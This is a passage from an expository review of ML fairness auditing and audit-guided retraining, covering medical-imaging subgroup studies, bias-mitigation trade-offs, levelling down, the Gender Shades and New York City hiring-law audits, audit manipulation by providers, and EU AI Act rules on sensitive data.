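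In the experiments, groups that were further apart gained more from their own data. The correlation between separation and gain ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when training could update the whole network. Alloula and colleagues also tested two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. Groups defined by view or scanning procedure were the furthest apart, and balancing by them raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect.

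The distance takes fairly little computation, because it needs only the existing network and labelled examples from each group. It tends to come out too high for small groups, and one group of skin images had only 60 examples. The experiments tested only swapping one group's data for another's. Adding new images, as DIM and HiBug2 do, could help even where swapping doesn't. A small distance between men and women would suggest that more images of one sex are unlikely to close a gap between them, but drains could still be causing that gap.

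### What an auditor can check before retraining

The auditor can begin as Olesen and colleagues did, by looking at the best and worst clusters, labelling a few hundred images for any feature that seems to differ, and counting how often that feature occurs by group and by outcome. The auditor can then balance the feature in the test set and measure the gap again, without retraining the model. If the gap shrinks, the feature is a better candidate than the protected attribute for grouping the training data.

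Some gaps between groups come from mixing different kinds of patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 models. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, they found no significant difference in any model. AUROC also differed by type of health insurance within hospitals in 59 models, but the difference was no longer significant when they compared patients of similar age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare but only 28% of those from people on Medicaid, so retraining on insurance groups would have been an indirect way of addressing age.

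These comparisons can miss real differences because splitting patients by hospital and age leaves fewer in each group. In one of the hospitals, the test could detect a difference in a typical model's AUROC between race groups only if it was at least about 0.08.

Lotfinia and colleagues also assessed how well each model ranks patients separately from its errors at the cut-off score, above which it reports a disease. They found no significant race gap in ranking within a hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the disease. The pattern held in further models, including some whose earlier training used equal numbers of images from each race category. In such a case, the auditor should examine the cut-off score before anyone retrains the network.

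The auditor should also check the labels for errors. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker distinguish annotation errors from two other causes of disparity: a disease may look different in different groups, or it may be more common in one of them. They argue that each cause may need a different correction. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists didn't disagree disproportionately about patients in any subgroup, so faulty labels probably weren't a major cause of its network's bias. But radiologists can agree even when the training labels are wrong. Software had extracted the "no finding" labels in both X-ray collections from written records, and Weng and colleagues found signs of frequent errors in them.

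A more direct test for reliance on a protected attribute is to change how strongly the network encodes it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect a condition while encouraging or discouraging the encoding of the patient's age or race. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the network is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. They found this pattern for race in networks that detect an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47 between encoding and unfairness. In a network that recognises acne, which is much more common in younger patients, age encoding had no significant effect on a large gap between age groups.

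The test needs many models (Brown and colleagues trained 125 for a single condition), and its results can be hard to interpret. They treated a correlation of 0.18 for acne as no shortcut, but 0.22 for fluid around the lungs as a small but significant shortcut. The two results are too close to justify very different corrections.

Showing that a network encodes an attribute doesn't establish how much its performance varies with that attribute. Brown and colleagues compared networks that could predict age about equally well but had trained on different data. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in one set and by 47% in the other. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines several kinds of shortcut check, which would let an auditor see whether the checks agree.

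Even when an audit suggests a likely cause for a subgroup's poor results, that cause needs testing. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* found that one of its worst subgroups contained many patients with pacemakers. Its authors suspected that the pacemakers were misleading the network, and retrained it using group DRO with membership of that subgroup as the group label. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a difference of this size could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't compare the result with networks retrained on other subgroups, so it doesn't show whether this subgroup was the right one to train on.

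## What retraining costs in accuracy and for other groups

Even when developers choose the right groups, retraining may not help those groups, and it may harm people outside them. In August 2026, Aslam and colleagues tested this on their six networks for classifying the sex of a face, which covered two kinds of network (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16) and three collections of photographs. They retrained each network in six ways, then audited the 36 retrained networks and compared them with the originals.

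The table shows three of the six corrections. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets. "Altered images" means ordinary training, without using groups, on photographs with random changes in brightness, contrast, blur and noise.

| Network and photographs | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group-weighted loss | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, UTKFace | 65.91% (92.34%) | 72.73% (89.41%) | 74.19% (92.70%) | 70.97% (93.21%) |
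| ResNet-50, FairFace | 71.74% (92.78%) | 70.97% (89.96%) | 74.29% (92.52%) | 74.29% (92.70%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 91.43% (98.94%) | 89.62% (98.67%) | 92.45% (99.00%) | 91.43% (99.04%) |
| ViT-B/16, UTKFace | 74.19% (93.67%) | 78.57% (93.46%) | 75.00% (93.57%) | 71.43% (92.39%) |
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 71.43% (93.04%) | 74.19% (92.05%) | 71.43% (92.82%) | 77.42% (93.12%) |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 90.57% (98.73%) | 88.57% (98.68%) | 91.11% (98.81%) | 89.58% (98.22%) |

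For ResNet-50 on UTKFace, group DRO cut the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.43 points to 16.68, more than any other correction, but almost a third of that cut came from lower overall accuracy. The network trained with the group-weighted loss had a wider gap, 18.51 points, but was more accurate than the group DRO network both overall and on the worst group.

On FairFace, group DRO narrowed ResNet-50's gap from 21.04 points to 18.99 even though both accuracies fell. On CelebA, it lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap for both kinds of network.

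Across the 36 corrected networks, worst-group accuracy rose in 20, stayed the same in six and fell in ten. Only seven networks improved worst-group accuracy without losing overall accuracy. Group DRO lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by nearly three points on UTKFace and FairFace, but no other correction lowered a network's overall accuracy by more than 1.3 points. Capping the weights at three times the average probably helped keep these losses small.

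These results are weak evidence about any single correction, because Aslam and colleagues used one random seed and the worst groups seem to have been tiny. An accuracy of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and 74.19% matches 23 out of 31. If those were the group sizes, the standard errors were about seven and eight points, so the eight-point improvement could easily be chance. The different sizes also suggest that a different group was worst after retraining. The group weights depended only on how many training images each group had, not on the audit's findings.

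### The large comparisons on tabular data

Studies of tabular data have many more repetitions, but their groups come from protected attributes that the researchers chose in advance. They therefore provide evidence about how corrections affect accuracy and other groups, but not about whether an automatic search finds groups worth correcting.

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods for reducing bias on eight tasks and seven kinds of model, four of them neural networks. They repeated each test 50 times, each with a new random split of the data. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, while performance on measures such as accuracy fell significantly in 53%. Both got worse in 25% of cases. The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

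A correction that makes a model fairer but less accurate may be no better than a crude alternative. To check this, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark called Fairea, which replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common label. Suppose 75% of people have low incomes, and a model classifies 85% of people correctly, predicting a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women. If a developer changes a random half of its predictions to "low income", the gap between men and women shrinks from 20 points to 10. Accuracy falls to 80%, halfway between the original 85% and the 75% from predicting "low income" for everyone. A worthwhile correction should therefore halve the gap while lowering accuracy by less than five points.

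Chen and colleagues (2023) used 11 methods to correct models for two protected attributes at once. On average, the methods beat the Fairea benchmark in 52.4% of cases and worsened both fairness and performance in 18.4%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at what happens to each group. They tested eight methods, with 20 repetitions, and compared a privileged group (the one the data tends to favour) with an unprivileged one. The share of people who received the favourable label fell significantly for the privileged group in 52.0% of cases and rose in 7.4%. For the unprivileged group, it rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. Two of the methods work on the training data, as audit-guided retraining does: reweighting, and Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples and removes those whose labels seem biased. Their average results were:

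| Rate | Original model | Reweighting | Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, privileged group | 70.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 60.5% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 33.4% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| False positive rate, unprivileged group | 22.9% | 26.7% | 27.9% |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern "zero-sum". The term fits reweighting well, because the privileged group's true positive rate fell by about as much as the other group's rose. With Fair-SMOTE, the other group's gain was more than twice the privileged group's loss. But with both methods, the true and false positive rates moved in the same direction within each group, so separate cut-off scores for the two groups could have a similar effect without any retraining.

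More recently, *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) searches for combinations of model settings and altered training data, then offers developers a choice of models, some more accurate and others fairer. d'Aloisio and Moussa report better fairness with little change in predictive performance across 11 scenarios. FairRF uses random forests, which are collections of decision trees, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, on tabular data, established corrections consistently outperformed newer ones based on large language models.

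### When correcting one attribute worsens another

Correcting a model for sex can make it less fair by race. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues corrected models for one protected attribute and measured fairness on a second that they had not corrected for. Fairness on the second attribute got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% with Fair-SMOTE.

The average exaggerates the problem because it counts even small declines. A correction with no real effect on the second attribute would still show a decline about half the time by chance. Reweighting showed a decline in 49.2% of cases, but a large and statistically significant one in only 2.5%. Large, significant declines occurred in 63.3% of cases for Fair-SMOTE and in 29.1% on average across all 11 methods.

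One way this happens is through people who belong to one favoured group and one disfavoured group. A model is often uncertain about them, and some corrections change uncertain predictions first. In this example, the four subgroups are the same size, and a correction for sex moves favourable labels from non-white men to white women:

| Group | Favourable labels before | Favourable labels after |
|---|---|---|
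| White men | 50% | 50% |
| Non-white men | 40% | 30% |
| White women | 30% | 40% |
| Non-white women | 20% | 20% |
| **Gap between men and women** | **20 points** | **10 points** |
| **Gap between white and non-white people** | **10 points** | **20 points** |

Retraining halves the gap by sex but doubles the gap by race. Non-white women, who were worst off, gain nothing and remain 30 points behind white men.

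Correcting for both attributes together avoids some of this, but it can have costs that accuracy doesn't show. On average, accuracy fell by 2.1% when the 11 methods corrected for one attribute and 2.4% when they corrected for two. F1 fell by 0.8% and 1.7%. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

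Suppose 170 of 1,000 people should receive a favourable label. The original model finds 85 of them, with 40 false positives, and the corrected model finds 40, with ten false positives. Accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 86.0%, because most people should get the unfavourable label and the corrected model gives it to almost everyone. F1 for the favourable label falls from 58% to 36%. If F1 is averaged over both labels, as Chen and colleagues do, it falls from 75% to 64%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Prejudice Remover, a method that adds a fairness penalty to training. When it corrected for two attributes, accuracy fell by 1.6% and F1 by 10.4%.

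### Levelling down in image networks

In most of the tabular comparisons, the disadvantaged group gained something. But Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that corrections for large image networks often helped neither group. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes of faces in CelebA and tested existing corrections for differences between men and women, including oversampling and fairness penalties. Every correction lowered accuracy for both sexes. The gap narrowed because the sex with higher accuracy lost more. For example, accuracies of 95% and 85% might fall to 88% and 83%.

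Zietlow and colleagues explain this by dividing a group's error into three parts. N is noise, from labels that disagree about the same image. B is bias in the statistical sense, meaning systematic errors that the model cannot avoid even with its training data. V is variance, the extra error on new data. For groups A and B, the gap is

gap = | (N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B) |

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and most image collections have one label per image, so the noise and bias terms are close to zero. That leaves the variance term, |V_A − V_B|, which developers can measure only on images outside the training set. A fairness penalty calculated on the training images therefore has almost no gap to correct. It can still disrupt training and make predictions worse, which can narrow the gap between groups because a network that guesses at random is equally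 inaccurate for every group.

Zietlow and colleagues' own method uses a separate set of images to find the worst-served group at each step, then generates new training images for that group. An image-generating network makes each new image by blending a real face with similar faces that have the same label. They also generated images without targeting any group, and comparing the two is a useful test of targeting. The table shows their results with 160,000 training images and four groups, defined by sex and by whether the face had the attribute in question. The last column gives the difference in true positive rate between men and women.

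| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 points |
| With untargeted generated images | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.91 points |
| With generated images for the worst group | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 points |

Targeting produced nearly all the improvement but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. When the groups were simply men and women, with 10,000 training images, targeting made almost no difference. Retraining with or without it raised accuracy slightly for the worse-served sex but widened the true positive rate gap by one to two points, so anyone judging by that gap alone would have rejected a small improvement.

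In another test, RandAugment, a standard method that randomly distorts training images regardless of group, raised worst-group accuracy from 89.15% to 90.17%. The generated images alone raised it to 89.63%, and the two together raised it to 90.33%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found that RandAugment improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. In its tests on seven datasets, with five runs each, well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialised corrections. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the paper used one rule to select the best ordinary model and another to select the best corrected ones.

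### The moral objection to levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues against levelling down with an example from lung cancer screening. An imaginary system misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers lower the threshold for calling a Black patient high risk, which finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms, until any further false alarms would be unacceptable. A gap remains, and they can close it only by labelling some high-risk white patients low risk. If this cuts the share of cancers found in white patients from 90% to 80%, the system misses 100 more cancers among every 1,000 white patients who will develop the disease, without benefiting any Black patient.

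This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness target, and changing uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing more confident ones in the disadvantaged group alone. Many reports then give only the gap between the groups, so readers can't see the loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most people who work on fairness want to help disadvantaged groups, and this result doesn't help those groups. Someone who values equality for its own sake might still see something good in it. But making white patients worse off also fails by the standards of prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians, who want everyone to have enough.

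The objection doesn't apply if one group can gain only when the other loses, as when a programme has a fixed number of places. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this, but their practical examples are less clear-cut than the cancer case. When they ran two popular fairness toolkits on census and credit data, the disadvantaged group gained while the other lost. They call this levelling down, although Chen and colleagues call much the same pattern zero-sum. In the credit example, the gain didn't require the loss. Nothing limits how many people a model can label as good credit risks, so the developer could have kept the disadvantaged group's gain without making the other group worse off.

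In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues applied a correction only to the unprivileged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The unprivileged group still benefited, and overall performance was similar to that of applying the correction to everyone. The total share of favourable labels was only about one percentage point higher than with the full correction. However, this requires knowing each person's group, and it wouldn't work if the number of favourable decisions were fixed.

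Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital might require a system to find at least 85% of cancers in each group, and a group already above 85% would lose nothing. Raising a group below 85% to the minimum may mean changing predictions made with fairly high confidence, so this can reduce overall accuracy more than levelling down does. In screening, it would lead to more unnecessary scans.

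Levelling down has also affected a system in public use. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads so that their audiences would be more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the fairness figures the settlement required but also made the ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement didn't require Meta to keep the total audience the same size.

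### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

The strongest evidence of a negligible loss of accuracy comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes with limited places, such as one in Kansas that could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. In the models chosen without regard to fairness, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues used earlier data to set a separate cut-off score for each group, then tested the cut-offs on later data. The true positive rates became nearly equal, and in all four programmes precision changed by less than one percentage point.

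The loss of accuracy was small, probably because the changes affected only people near the cut-off. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 40 people who each have a 50% chance of needing help with 40 from another group who each have a 45% chance. On average, it will reach two fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a programme has more places, or when the available information predicts the outcome much better for one group than for another. Their results show that bias can be corrected with little loss of accuracy, but they didn't retrain their models for fairness or use neural networks, so retraining a neural network might reduce accuracy more.

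*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) added a fairness penalty to training, and accuracy fell on every dataset as fairness improved. The size of the drop depended on how far the original model was from the fairness target.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the training data stays fixed. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that if the most accurate possible model has unequal errors and nothing can improve it for the worst-served group, equalizing the errors requires making it worse for others. But developers can often improve it for that group by collecting more data. A fairness penalty usually changes the training goal but not the data, so some loss of accuracy is likely.

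A developer may also be able to choose a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of models that are almost equally accurate but can differ in fairness, and offers ways to find the fairest. Choosing a fairer model won't always be enough. In the Kansas programme, before adjusting the cut-offs, Rodolfa and colleagues found a significant disparity in every model they tried.

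Results can also depend on the application. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight techniques, including oversampling and filling in missing values, on random forests in five fields. It found clear fairness gains in finance and none in economics. But the finance dataset was German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, and *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* found erratic results on the same dataset. The difference may therefore be due more to the datasets than to the fields.

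### What a sound test needs

A test of retraining should use people whose records played no part in the audit, the training or the choice of settings. d'Aloisio and Moussa set aside 30% of their data for a final test, but according to one passage of their paper, the search scored its candidate models on that same data. If the network will make decisions about future cases, the test data should ideally be later than the training data, as in Rodolfa and colleagues' study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a subgroup's accuracy from 66% to 74%, a developer would need to test the original and retrained networks on about 500 members of the subgroup each, or fewer if both are tested on the same people.

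The test data should have the same mix of people and outcomes as the population the model will be used on. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* warns that balanced test data can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, and 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are qualified. The model selects 56% of the first group and 38% of the second. If the test data has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people in each group, the model selects 50% of both, which hides the 18-point gap.

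Developers should also train each version several times with different random seeds. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier work in which changing the seed alone greatly changed a model's measured fairness. In one study of clinical text that it cites, corrections brought no significant improvement once the researchers accounted for variation between seeds. Yet 25 of 48 fairness papers surveyed in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reported a fairness result without error bars. More seeds don't make up for a small test group, because testing ten networks on the same 44 people still provides little information about anyone else.

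The results should include each group's selection rate and true and false positive rates before and after retraining. These figures would reveal levelling down, as they did on COMPAS, where TestSGD closed a gap by labelling far more men in one subgroup high risk. They would also show whether a group gained from better predictions or only from a lower threshold. If its true positive rate rises and its false positive rate falls, the network has become better at distinguishing positive cases from negative ones in that group.

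A second search for biased subgroups should cover attributes and combinations that the first one left out, because a correction can shift bias to other groups. Long searches produce false alarms, so the developer needs separate data to confirm new findings. Choosing models separately for small groups is also risky. When Rodolfa and colleagues selected the best model for each racial or ethnic group, the results were less fair to Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, than when they used one model for everyone. The estimate of the chosen model's performance was probably too high because the group was so small.

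Finally, the test should separate the effect of the audit from the effects of extra training and extra data. If the correction adds new examples, that takes four networks:

| Network | What its result shows |
|---|---|
| Original | The starting point |
| Original data, trained for as many extra steps | The effect of longer training |
| Same number of new examples, chosen at random | The added effect of more data |
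| Same number of new examples from the discovered subgroups | The added effect of the audit |

The developer should tune each network with the same effort. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) varied the learning rate, the network's design and other settings for seven corrections, and found that a comparison at a single setting can hide trends. If the developer tunes only the corrected network, some of its advantage may come from the tuning.

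## When an audit without retraining is the better choice

Few organisations can train four versions of a network, each with several random seeds, and test them on hundreds of people from one small subgroup. Some can't retrain at all, because another company owns the network. An audit on its own needs much less:

| | Audit only | Audit-guided retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | Its predictions | Usually its parameters, and a way to release a new version |
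| Training data | None | The original data or a labelled substitute |
| Protected attributes | For the test cases | For the test cases and, with most methods, the training cases |
| Compute | One prediction per test case, plus the search | Several training runs, plus a second search |
| Fresh test data | One set to search and one to confirm the findings | The same, plus a set for the re-audit |
| Authority | Someone to choose the fairness measure | Someone who can also accept losses for other groups |

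The last row matters more for retraining because a mistake there changes what happens to people. Zhang and Wang treated "high risk" as the favourable label on COMPAS, and their retrained network labelled far more men in one subgroup as high risk. The same mistake in an audit would have produced a misleading figure that readers could challenge.

Many teams haven't settled on a measure of fairness. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 people who worked on AI projects at a large South American software company. They found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and apply. They also reported poor data, too little time and a lack of suitable tools, and most of their testing was improvised. They wanted automated tools, clearer guidelines and closer work between developers and testers. The interviews cover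 only one company, but a team in this position would probably gain more from a careful audit than from retraining a network to close a gap the team can't yet define.

### Why outside auditors rarely retrain

An outside auditor can usually only send inputs to a network and record the outputs. The company controls the parameters, the training data and the records of how people use the product. Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial face-analysis products with the same access as any paying customer. Multiaccuracy can correct a network's outputs with only that access, but the company would still have to install the correction.

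An auditor who retrains a network and then tests it has an interest in finding that the retraining worked. New York City requires employers to use an independent auditor, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. A network that has trained on the audit's test cases will also do better on them than on new people, so those cases are no longer a reliable test.

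Separating auditing from retraining makes it harder to find the cause of a gap. Olesen and colleagues used the network's features to discover the role of chest drains, and an auditor with only predictions can't see those features. A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by having one internal team investigate and retrain while another keeps a private test set.

### What changed after *Gender Shades*

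In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified the gender of people in photographs. They sent the companies their results that December and published the companies' names in February 2018. In August 2018, Buolamwini and a colleague repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies. "Gap" here means the difference in error rate between the worst and best of four groups defined by gender and skin type.

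| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The three companies in the first audit closed their gaps by lowering error rates for darker-skinned women, which fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly.

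The auditors didn't change any of the networks, but the companies probably retrained them. IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised training data in their announcements, although neither explained exactly what it had changed. The case is therefore better evidence for an outside audit followed by a correction by the company than for leaving a network alone.

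It is also hard to know how much of the improvement the audit caused. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 results, so their progress can't be compared with that of the three companies the audit named. The auditors didn't share their photographs, but they published enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set and tune its product to it.

The second test did expose a misleading figure. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only predictions its network made with more than 99% confidence, which left out many of the difficult cases.

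Better results on this task left open whether the companies should sell face recognition. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over race, IBM left the market and Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a federal law was in place. The audit was only one influence on these decisions, but critics could cite it as evidence for restricting a product as well as for improving it.

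The effort to improve the data also caused harm. After the audit, IBM collected a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

### What New York City's audits have changed

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced few public audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Some employers responded by avoiding automated hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

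The most complete review, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covers 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's (an impact ratio below 0.8). US federal agencies have generally treated such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, though it isn't the legal test for discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio.

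Many of the published ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown, and all of them could be women, then

40 / (100 + 20) ≤ women's selection rate ≤ (40 + 20) / (100 + 20)

The rate lies between 33% and 50%, so the ratio could be from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The 70% figure rests on an extreme assumption, and it fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

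Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores can't detect bias in the tool. Employers can also pool their data with that of other companies, so a report may contain little or nothing about the employer that publishes it.

It isn't clear whether the law has made any tool fairer. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, and the reports often lacked the information needed to tell whether a tool had changed between audits. In December 2025, the state comptroller found significant gaps in the city's enforcement (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Enforcement may become stricter, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive approach from the responsible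 department, though this refers to the department's work in general.

*Gender Shades* had several advantages over the New York audits. It tested competing companies on the same photographs, named them side by side and led to a second test. In New York, each employer publishes a report on its own website, sometimes replacing the previous year's.

Neither case compares an audit alone with audit-guided retraining on the same outcome. In *Gender Shades*, the companies made changes that outsiders couldn't see, and in the retraining experiments by Aslam, Zhang and others, the researchers had already decided to retrain. A direct comparison might start with 40 products in which an audit had found a gap. Half of the owners would receive only a report, and the other half would also retrain. A year later, auditors would test all 40 products on new people and measure error rates for the same subgroups,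 even where the owners had done nothing. This would need the cooperation of many companies, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), which reviewed 95 studies, found little collaboration with industry and few methods close to ready for commercial use.

### Correcting only the cases an auditor tests

A company that knows which cases an auditor will test can pass without improving its network. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library. According to the report, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the results, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

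In a fairness audit, the company could change some of its answers to the test cases and leave the network as it was. For demographic parity, the smallest number of changes it needs is

changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

rounded up to a whole number. In an audit of 400 people with 200 in each group, hiding one percentage point takes two changed answers. If the smaller group has only 40 people, four changed answers can hide ten points.

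An auditor can try to catch this by including cases for which it already knows the network's real answer, perhaps from using the product as a customer. If the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k of these checks, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changed answers out of 400, five checks and a q of 0.8, the chance is only 2%.

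Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the choice of test cases from the company. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the company records its answer to every one. The auditor then reads only a random sample of the answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor can also check that the company hasn't altered its answers since recording them. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it would have to change answers across the whole candidate set to manipulate the audit. The method adds about a tenth of a second of computation per lookup in a one-gigabyte database.

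They calculated the effect on three datasets, assuming twice as many candidates as test cases and a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. For race on COMPAS, an auditor making 50 checks would catch the company 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% of the time with hidden test cases. In most of the other examples, hiding the test cases roughly doubled the chance of detection.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. In the ordinary audit, the company removes half of its gap, but in the hidden one, the calculation assumes that it removes the whole gap from the candidate set. It would rarely need to, because a random half of the candidates will closely resemble the full set. A rough calculation suggests that for an 80% chance of passing on COMPAS, it would need to change about 95 answers instead of the 156 in the published figures. The chance of detection would then be about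 75%, not much better than 68%.

Small groups are hard to protect under either method. In a set of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the data, an auditor making 50 checks would catch the company less than 3% of the time, even with hidden test cases. The company also knows the candidate set, so it could treat those cases differently from its real customers.

### The law on using protected attributes

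Auditing a model by race requires data on people's race, as do most corrections. EU data-protection law places special restrictions on data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not on sex or age. Meanwhile, van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and correct any they find.

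An amendment adopted in July 2026 deals with this conflict in a new Article 4a. The text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, lets providers of high-risk systems process restricted data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers must limit reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception also covers some other providers and organisations that use AI systems.

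The EU AI Act classifies recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses. An amendment postponed the start of the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 4a treats detection and correction alike, so it gives a provider no general reason to stop at an audit. But its limits affect some corrections more than others. A provider that deletes the data after a correction may have to collect it again for a later audit. Article 4a also probably doesn't allow a company to use each applicant's ethnicity in every decision, as separate cut-off scores would require.

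The AI Act's debiasing exception may not cover every subgroup that an automatic search finds. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, which discusses an earlier version, argues that lawmakers probably had in mind traits protected by discrimination law, such as ethnicity. A company that found a gap for trade union members might not be able to rely on the exception.

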